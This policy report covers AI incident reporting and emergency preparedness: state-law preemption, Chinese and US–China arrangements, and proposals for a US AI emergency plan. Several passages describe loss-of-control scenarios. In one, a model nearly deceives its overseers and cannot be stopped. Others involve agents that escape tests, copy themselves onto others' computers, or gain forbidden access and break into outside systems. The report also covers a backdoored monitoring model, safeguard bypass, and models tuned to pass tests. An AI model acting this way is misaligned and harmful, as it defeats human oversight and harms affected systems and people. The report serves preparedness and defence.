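Federal attempts to override state AI laws go back to 2025. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's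 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC objected that neither the president nor the commission has this power. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* likewise says that overriding these laws generally takes an act of Congress.

Political pressure has worked better than legal argument. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

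#### The bills in Congress

A draft House bill in June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and extended the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override. Fiefia, one of the signatories, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

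The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version, which would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

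Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes the November version more likely to pass the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trahan will therefore need Republican support, and more of it if Trump vetoes the bill.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues for one set of rules because differing state requirements are costly, especially for small companies. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption, but this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Schruers's argument is stronger for AI products in general than for incident reports. Small businesses do not train models with 10²⁶ operations, and New York copied California's definition,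 so a developer can apply the same test in both states and meet both deadlines by using the shorter one.

California also has a way to avoid duplicate reports. Its Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A company that chooses to follow the federal standard and then breaks it also breaks California law. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are unlikely to qualify because they set no mandatory deadline.

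#### What would disappear

Trahan's office listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post warns that the bill does not make this preemption depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, perhaps because they compel companies to speak, states still could not enforce the displaced laws. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that ends the preemption if the federal duties lapse.

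An override with no working federal substitute would end California's deadlines, its fines for late reports and probably its yearly summary, as well as New York's 72-hour rule and the Illinois audits. Whistleblowers might keep some formal protection but could no longer point to a breach of the reporting rules. The July bill would leave general state laws in place, so Bonta could continue his suit against OpenAI. However, he would have to learn of the next incident from the company, a victim or the press. The SIF's demand for immediate disclosure has no evident legal force. Developers would still have to report serious incidents to the AI Office in Brussels but would have no comparable duty to tell anyone in the United States.

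## China's emergency planning and the US–China incident channel

China requires some organisations to report a serious cybersecurity incident within an hour, a much shorter deadline than those for AI incidents in the EU, California or New York. It is less clear whether anyone would have to report an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December neither had said publicly which incidents it would cover or who would answer.

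### How AI enters Chinese emergency planning

China's main disaster plan, the National Emergency Response Plan, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the country's cabinet, revised it in February 2025 and included AI safety among the risks it addresses. Two months later President Xi Jinping told the party's Politburo that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies.

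The plan leaves most details to specialised plans, and China appears to have no published national plan for AI incidents. The nearest equivalent is a 2017 cybersecurity plan, under which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates the response to serious incidents on computer networks. Like the 2016 US plan, it suits attacks on computers better than misuse of an AI model.

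| Text | Date | Status | What it adds for AI emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Binding | Inspectors can question companies that offer AI services to the public |
| National Emergency Response Plan | Revised February 2025 | Directs officials | Treats AI safety as a national risk |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Published September 2025 | Guidance | Describes risks, including loss of control, and suggests safeguards |
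| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures | In force November 2025 | Binding | Sets deadlines in hours |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Binding | Commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks |

The amended Cybersecurity Law is the first version of the law to mention AI. Its article on AI mostly commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening supervision, and does not itself require developers to report AI incidents.

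### Reporting within hours

The CAC's reporting measures apply to organisations that run networks in China or provide services over them. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on which organisation has it.

| Organisation affected | Who receives the first report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | The regulator for its industry, and the police | 1 hour |
| Central government body | Its own department's cybersecurity office | 2 hours |
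| Any other network operator | The provincial branch of the CAC | 4 hours |

For the most serious incidents, whoever receives the report must alert the national CAC within another half-hour or hour. An organisation that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and the rest later. It must submit a full report within 30 days of finishing its response. If it had taken reasonable precautions and reported on time, officials may reduce or waive its punishment. This resembles the safe harbour that Kara of GovAI proposed for Western laws.

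The measures' definition of an incident covers software defects and human error as well as attacks, so an agent's intrusion could count even if no criminal was behind it. But an incident has to be reported only if it is severe enough, for example if it leaks more than a million people's personal data or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). If an agent got into a Chinese statistics portal, as OpenAI's agent got into an Australian one, and took no personal data, the portal's operator would probably not have to report it. The duty to report also seems to fall mainly on the organisation whose network is harmed, so the agent's developer probably would not have to report an intrusion into someone else's network.

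The generative AI measures have a similar gap. They require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give the inspectors technical help, but they exclude models that a company develops without offering to the public in China. Most of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare breach were of that kind.

### Who would respond, and who tests the models

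In practice, Chinese officials can enter a developer's offices without relying on these measures. The government has sent representatives of the CAC and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, to AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. American officials, by contrast, had to use export controls to take two Anthropic models offline.

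Authority over AI is nonetheless split among several bodies, including the CAC, the planning agency and the ministries for industry and science. China has no central body dedicated to AI safety. Delo adds that some of these agencies lack technical skill, while many of the best experts work at private research institutes that cannot make a company hand over its newest model or internal logs. In an emergency, officials with the power to stop a model might therefore first have to find someone who understands it. The UK's AISI cannot compel companies either, but its experts work inside the government.

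Little is known about official testing for dangerous capabilities. The assessments that Chinese companies complete before launching a public service have focused largely on the model's output, such as whether it includes banned political content. The Governance Framework warns that AI could escape human control or help people obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but companies do not have to follow it. The CAC has recently called for safety testing, supervision of models' behaviour and protection against loss of control.

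The best public test results come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it reported on tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-copying. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", its thresholds for unacceptable risk. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

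There appears to be no public account of a Chinese developer reporting a control incident under the CAC's measures, or of a national exercise for one. No Chinese government body has published evaluations comparable to those of AISI or CAISI. The deadlines look good as written, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has applied them to AI.

### What the two governments agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. But Bessent was already telling CNBC that both sides had agreed to an "incident line", according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it took place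 within their trade negotiations.

Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese government said "in November".

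The accounts differ more on what the leaders discussed. The White House said they agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and Chinese statements have kept calling the technology AI. The ministry also said the leaders discussed the subject in depth, but Trump said they didn't spend much time on it and mostly talked about the new name, as VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported.

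The US and China also want different things from international rules. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Three days after the summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, while Trump opposes any "globalist" regulation. Governments can operate a warning line despite such disagreements. A bigger problem is that neither statement defines "incident".

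### What has followed

Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, published the most detailed agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. In it, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been short in September, so the two countries would discuss specifics in November. The commentary proposed that they agree on what counts as a major risk, which events to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side doesn't respond.

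Bessent's public plans were vaguer. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin (2026), also wanted the talks to turn to what developers must do before release.

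Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement Bessent described would also not establish whom an official should call about a runaway agent.

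| What a working channel needs | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Senior officials in charge | Bessent and He |
| Contact point that answers at any hour | None announced |
| List of events to report | None published |
| Deadline for a warning | None published |
| Test of the line | None reported |
| Follow-up dialogue | Planned for 27 November, but no public report that it took place |

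The date comes from *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The officials may have met without announcing it, or may have treated the talks in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

Even with a finished channel, the two governments could share only what they know. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, and China's rules may miss incidents inside a developer's lab. No channel could have carried a warning about the Medicare breach during the 54 days before OpenAI discovered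 it.

### What made the Moscow–Washington hotline work

The best-known crisis line between rival states connects Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, official messages took hours to reach the other capital. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to create a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It carried typed messages instead of voices, which gave each side time to translate accurately and think before replying.

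The agreement made each government responsible for keeping its end of the link running at all times and delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators on both sides tested the link every hour, often with passages from literature, so they would have noticed a broken line within about an hour rather than during a crisis.

The 1963 agreement left the leaders to decide what was urgent. A second agreement, in 1971, specified events that each side had to report to the other. Each promised to give immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could risk nuclear war. Each also had to warn the other if its early-warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create such a risk. Officials did not have to know who was at fault before giving notice.

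The line proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but could not tell their purpose. Chinese officials would face the same difficulty if an American agent appeared on their networks.

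An incident channel doesn't help if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused the call. An agreement cannot guarantee an answer, but routine use may make one more likely, because staff who exchange minor notices every month have less reason to treat a call as a concession.

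An AI channel would also need to reach companies, which hold most of the facts about an AI incident and may be the only ones who can stop it. The nuclear channel did not need this because the American and Soviet governments controlled their own weapons. A duty officer in Washington would need the phone number of an engineer at every large developer, and a monthly test should include calling one of them. Bessent and He are senior enough to reach their leaders, but they deal with each other mainly on trade. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions.

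### Which incidents to report

Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An event like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

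Triolo's threshold is better for government networks and critical infrastructure, since someone could mistake an accident for an attack as soon as they notice the intrusion. Chan's makes more sense for everything else, because duty officers would otherwise spend their time on agents that got into online shops. Very few warnings need to reach a president. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would quickly escalate an incident that affects nuclear command systems or something similarly critical.

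### Whether to share incident information with a rival

The main reason to warn a rival government about an AI incident is to prevent it from retaliating for something nobody ordered. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. He nonetheless called a hotline "a step in the right direction", according to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

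Suppose an American developer discovers that its test agent is inside a Chinese power company's network. The Chinese operator sees only commands arriving from servers in the United States. A useful message to the Chinese government could include the time the agent got in, the addresses it used, the systems it reached and the time the developer shut it down. The government could compare this with its own logs and see whether the commands had stopped.

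The obvious objection to such a message is that it confirms that a developer's controls failed and gives clues about what an unreleased model can do. If it explained how the agent got in, it might also reveal a software flaw that nobody had yet repaired. Chinese rules require makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft suggested in 2022 that parts of the Chinese state might be stockpiling such flaws for use in attacks. Chinese officials have equal reason to worry about American intelligence agencies.

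However, the message in the example mostly contains facts that the power company could find in its own logs. The sender can leave out the model's design and training, and can report the details of the flaw to the software's maker instead of including them in the message. Exchanging methods for testing models, as Bessent proposed, carries more risk, because a detailed test for hacking or biological skills could help a rival improve its own models. The two governments could start the incident line without first deciding whether to exchange testing methods.

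A rival could also abuse the hotline by launching a deliberate attack and then claiming that an AI agent had acted on its own, or by sending false alarms to see how the other side reacts. But a state can already deny responsibility without a hotline. The recipient doesn't have to believe a warning or lower its defences, and it can check any times and addresses the warning includes. If a state kept reporting the same "accident", others would soon stop believing it.

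The more likely danger is that rivalry will interrupt the channel. On 16 November, days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury therefore leads the AI dialogue while helping to write restrictions that might cause China to leave it. The incident line would be safer with technical offices that keep working when trade talks break down.

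## Proposals for a US AI emergency plan

The United States appears to have no published plan for an AI emergency, so an official who received a warning from Beijing would have to improvise. Researchers have proposed most parts of such a plan since 2024, and officials have started on a few. Two parts are still mostly missing: clear legal authority to stop a dangerous system inside the country, and a way to bring in outside experts within days.

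### Three scenarios from 2024

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how well federal officials could detect and respond to three emergencies. They chose scenarios that many AI researchers consider plausible and did not estimate how likely each was.

In the first, people lose control of a model. A developer uses its newest model to do AI research, which makes the research ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model can almost deceive the scientists who oversee it. Safety staff ask for a slowdown, but executives refuse because a less careful competitor might overtake them. The scientists increasingly rely on security measures that earlier versions of the model designed and that nobody fully understands, and eventually they cannot stop the model.

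In the second scenario, a developer pauses work on a similar model to build better safeguards. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model without those safeguards. The state might lose control of the model or use it to attack other countries.

The third involves biological weapons. A company publishes the weights of a model that can help design pathogens, trusting its safeguards to block requests for such help. Within months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards.

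Wasil and colleagues propose a response only for the first scenario. They say that within 48 hours of seeing the warning signs, the government should halt the model's development, secure its weights and convene experts in AI and national security. They leave it to future work to establish what powers officials would need for this. For the other two scenarios they recommend prevention, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

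They found weaknesses in detection, escalation and response. Company staff would probably see the danger first, and officials might hear of it late. A junior official who did hear might not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who did not see why a model that speeds up AI research is a security threat. Senior officials who understood the threat would have no plan to follow.

| Weakness in 2024 | Progress by December 2026 | What is still missing |
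|---|---|---|
| Officials hear late | CAISI tests some models before release, and the NSA can designate dangerous ones | Developers need not take part or show officials models they use only internally |
| Nobody knows whom to tell | The SIF is the contact point for companies | The SIF is due to disband in February 2027 |
| No plans for specific scenarios | Federal guidance tells developers how to handle control incidents | No published plan for what the government itself would do |
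| Weights are poorly protected | NSPM-11 ordered partnerships with companies against theft | Companies need not take part |
| No fast way to warn other countries | The United States and China agreed on an incident channel | No announced contact point |

One gap has widened since Wasil and colleagues wrote their paper, because President Biden's order, which required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results, is no longer in force.

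Some of their cheaper proposals would still help. They suggest that officials interview researchers at the three to five leading developers every month, and place inspectors inside companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, so monthly interviews would have given officials at least one chance to hear about it. The interviewers would need to talk to the engineers, because the managers in charge of incident response knew too little about what the agents were doing.

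The SIF is considering something similar. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that it was studying how the government could independently check companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

### Loss of control and the exercises

RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the government, has studied loss of control in more depth. Its report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect model weights and the techniques used to train models. It also recommends that developers build security into their systems from the start and encourage a culture in which staff take safety seriously.

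*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Emergency teams could respond to the first kind by, for example, shutting down data centres despite the economic damage. The second kind would require limiting in advance what a hostile AI system could attack. Responders would probably not know at first which kind they faced, so an emergency plan would need to let officials order costly shutdowns before they were certain.

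RAND has also run exercises in which participants act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which four groups faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible actions and recommend one to the president.

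A second exercise concerned the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage wanted aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. In a real crisis, a cabinet could therefore spend its first hours arguing over a definition. It would help to agree in advance on which test results or events call for urgent action.

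The largest of these exercises, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), dealt with a hypothetical pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Its ten sessions involved 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists.

Other governments have taken part in exercises too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed by RAND's European arm with the UK's AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank.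 CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, called its findings preliminary but urged governments to start work on the hardest scenarios immediately.

No US agency appears to have published the results of its own exercise on loss of control. CISA's two AI exercises in 2024 led to a playbook, but it covers sharing information about cyberattacks. RAND's exercises can show where senior people disagree, but not whether anyone at a developer would answer the phone on a Saturday night or whether an engineer could shut down every copy of a model within an hour. To test that, agencies and companies would have to rehearse with the staff and equipment they would use in an emergency.

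### An early warning system for dangerous capabilities

Interviews and inspectors would bring news to the government, but someone then has to judge it and act on it. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a system for this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). They adapted the way security researchers report software flaws, and divided the work among three groups:

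- **Finders** report evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. They could be developers, government testers or outside researchers.
- **A coordinator** receives the reports, assesses them and passes on the important ones.
- **Defenders** are the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm. They analyse the danger further and prepare for it.

Suppose a government tester finds that an unreleased model can redesign a toxin so that the companies that make DNA to order would not recognise it. The coordinator asks a second laboratory to repeat the test, then alerts those companies and the health department. The companies update their screening software before the model's release, and the developer may also agree to delay it by a few weeks.

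Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, already does something like this for software flaws, but nothing comparable is known to exist for the abilities of AI models. CAISI would be a reasonable coordinator because it already works with developers and specialists across the government, though the NSA would be better for reports about hacking.

The system has two weaknesses. Attackers could learn what to try from a detailed report, so the coordinator would have to restrict who sees it, but defenders who know too little may prepare for the wrong thing. The warning may also come too late. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks. Banks might fix most of their software in that time, but a small water utility with old equipment probably could not.

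### Bringing outside experts into government

Good assessments require experts, most of whom work outside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report by the Institute for Law & AI, examines how quickly officials could bring them in during a crisis. It describes seven emergencies that could plausibly occur within two to five years. In one, hackers steal a model with strong biological skills and post its weights online. In another, an AI agent built by US intelligence for spying escapes from a test and spreads across the internet.

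The report examines a case in which power grid operators use an AI system to detect attacks. Power flows begin to fluctuate while the system keeps reporting no problems, and the operators suspect that a foreign state has planted a backdoor in the system. Leaving it running may help the attacker, but switching it off would remove their main defence during a possible attack. They need people who can examine the model quickly, and few such people work for the government.

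The report found three promising ways to hire them, each with a serious drawback.

| Hiring route | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the expert's employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the leading developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Can be used for people from companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
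| Schedule A appointment | Fewer limits on the work | No cost sharing, so the pay gap with industry remains |

Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get either, which rules out many AI experts living in the United States. Past drug use can also disqualify people.

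Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. An engineer who owns shares in a developer might have to sell them before advising the government, which is a lot to ask for three weeks' work. If a model is stolen, the experts who know it best work for the company that lost it, and the company will need them as much as the government does.

The Institute for Law & AI makes six recommendations:

1. List the AI security experts that agencies already employ.
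2. Create a reserve corps of experts who have already passed their checks.
3. Put outside organisations on retainer so that they can start work immediately.
4. Create a new hiring route for experts from companies.
5. Speed up security clearances.
6. Employ recruiters who can judge AI skills.

The reserve is the most ambitious of these, and the institute thinks it is the only one that might be enough by itself. Members would train together and get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. But retainers could be ready sooner. When OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack, a team of three learned a lot in six days at OpenAI's offices. A standing contract with such groups would let officials start the same kind of work without hiring anyone.

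#### The reserve ordered in June 2026

President Trump has formally adopted the idea of a reserve. In NSPM-11, the White House told Kupor, who also directs the federal personnel office, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve by 3 October 2026. Its members would come from outside government and help with AI security problems when needed.

The memorandum's public text does not mention members' pay, clearances, job protection or training, which would determine whether the reserve could act within days. Kupor could also meet the deadline without recruiting anyone. There appears to be no public report of progress.

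His office's experience with Tech Force suggests that recruitment will be slow. Tech Force is a separate programme, not meant for emergencies, that brings early-career technologists into government for two years. By May 2026, five months after its launch, it had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. In November it had about 500 engineers, half the goal for its first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which was not meant for emergencies either, hired even fewer people, around 250 in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

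### What a president could order

A president has many powers that might help in an AI emergency, but most were written for other problems.

| Power | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand information from developers, or put government orders for computing first | Its main authorities expired in September 2025, so officials would first need to confirm that Congress had renewed them |
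| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freeze assets and block transactions | The threat must come wholly or mostly from abroad |
| Export controls | Require a licence for foreign access to a model | Using a model online may not count as an export |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Close or take over facilities for communication by wire | Requires a war or threat of war, and nobody has tested it on AI data centres |
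| Search warrants | Seize computers, or remove malicious code from them remotely | A judge must find probable cause, normally of a crime |
| CISA emergency directives | Make agencies disconnect a system | Cover only civilian federal systems |
| Federal contracts | Stop buying from a company | The company can keep running its model |

Under NSPM-11, agencies must end national security contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including its policy that AI systems be controllable. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The threat of losing contracts could persuade a supplier to improve, but ending a contract would not immediately stop a model.

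Investigators might be able to use a warrant to remove an AI agent that had copied itself onto strangers' computers. In 2021 a court let the FBI remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers in the United States without first asking the owners. To get similar permission, investigators would have to persuade a judge that someone had committed a crime, which would be difficult if no person had intended the break-in.

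None of these powers clearly covers an American company that has lost control of its model on its own servers, with no foreign power or crime involved. A president might claim authority directly from the Constitution, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1952, after President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

In most cases the company would probably stop its own model. OpenAI did so in July, although it took nine days to find the last version still running. The government's lack of power to order a suspension would matter most if a developer disagreed that its model was dangerous, as in the loss-of-control scenario. Congress could pass a narrow law that let officials suspend a model for a few days, with quick review by a judge.

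### Rules that wait for a trigger

A law of this kind would need to specify when officials could use it. Lawmakers could write the rule in advance and have it take effect only when a stated condition is met, which Wasil and colleagues call a "red-line" or "trigger". For example, Congress could require extra security for any model that can carry out a complete cyberattack on a well-defended network. Developers would face no new burden until they built such a model, and officials would not have to write the rule during a crisis.

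*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the government define the point at which using AI to automate AI research would probably pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that this would do more good than harm, partly because officials might carry it out badly. They therefore want preparations that are cheap, don't penalise cautious developers and don't create a regulator that others could misuse.

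#### False alarms

Even a good test will produce many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose officials test 50 models a year and one of them is truly dangerous. The test detects a dangerous model 95% of the time and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones. In an average year:

- correct alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms: 49 × 0.04 = 1.96

About two-thirds of the alarms would be false. If the rule halted a company's work each time, developers would soon lobby to abolish it.

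If the rule also required a second, independent test with the same accuracy to flag a model, false alarms would fall to about 0.08 a year, and about 92% of alarms would be correct. However, officials would catch 90% of dangerous models instead of 95%. In practice, two tests often share the same flaws, so the gain would be smaller.

It would therefore make sense to increase the response in steps. A first alarm could require the developer to notify officials, protect the weights and submit to another test. Only a second alarm would trigger a suspension. Developers might still train models to score just below the alarm threshold, which is a good reason to keep some test questions secret.

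#### Misuse of emergency powers

Presidents can also keep emergency powers long after the original emergency. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, so ending one normally takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The export restriction on two Anthropic models in June shows a more immediate danger. Officials acted on evidence they did not share, against a company the administration was already in a dispute with. A trigger could reduce this risk by requiring officials to show that a model had met a published condition. It would offer little protection if the White House could influence the test results, which is a reasonable worry given the reported plan to move CAISSI officials there. An outside panel could confirm the result within a few days. Any order restricting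 a model should also lapse automatically, as British emergency regulations do after 30 days.

### The first 72 hours after a theft

Wasil and colleagues' second scenario, a theft by a foreign state, is a good test of existing arrangements because the government wrote its cyber plans for similar events. In this invented example, an American developer discovers on a Friday evening that an employee has copied the weights of an unreleased model that is exceptionally good at hacking. The copy has gone to a rented server in Ohio and from there to a foreign intelligence service.

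The theft could have been quick. If the model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits a second, copying them out would take about 13 minutes. If the developer had limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, the transfer would have taken about 22 hours, and monitors might have caught it in time.

| Hours | Who acts | Action | Authority | Where no plan is known |
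|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Developer | Blocks the employee, saves the logs, calls the FBI | Control of its own systems | Whether and when it must call |
| 6–24 | FBI | Questions the employee, searches the Ohio server | Laws on computer crime and economic espionage, with warrants | |
| 6–24 | CISA | Helps the developer secure its network | The developer's consent | How to protect rival developers from the same thief |
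| 6–24 | Cyber Response Group | Sets up a coordination group | The 2016 cyber incident plan | Who leads on the model itself |
| 24–48 | NSA and other intelligence agencies | Look for the copy abroad | Foreign intelligence powers | |
| 24–48 | CAISSI and the NSA | Estimate what the thief can do with the model | Agreement with the developer | Who must do this, and how fast |
| 48–72 | CISA and Treasury | Warn banks, hospitals and utilities | Voluntary programmes such as Gold Eagle | What to tell them and the public |
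| 48–72 | President | Imposes sanctions, or orders a cyber operation against the thief | International Emergency Economic Powers Act; military powers | What would justify each step |

The first call is the weakest point. No federal law yet requires developers to make it, California's law covers stolen weights only if someone is killed or injured, and the SIF has no clear power to enforce its demand for disclosure. Most developers would probably call anyway to get the FBI's help. But their lawyers might advise waiting until Monday morning, when the company would know more, and by then about 60 of the 72 hours would be gone.

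The criminal investigation has a clearer legal basis here, because the theft is plainly a crime and the culprit is foreign. Emergency economic powers, which are poorly suited to a rogue American model, also work well in this case, but arrests and sanctions will not recover the weights.

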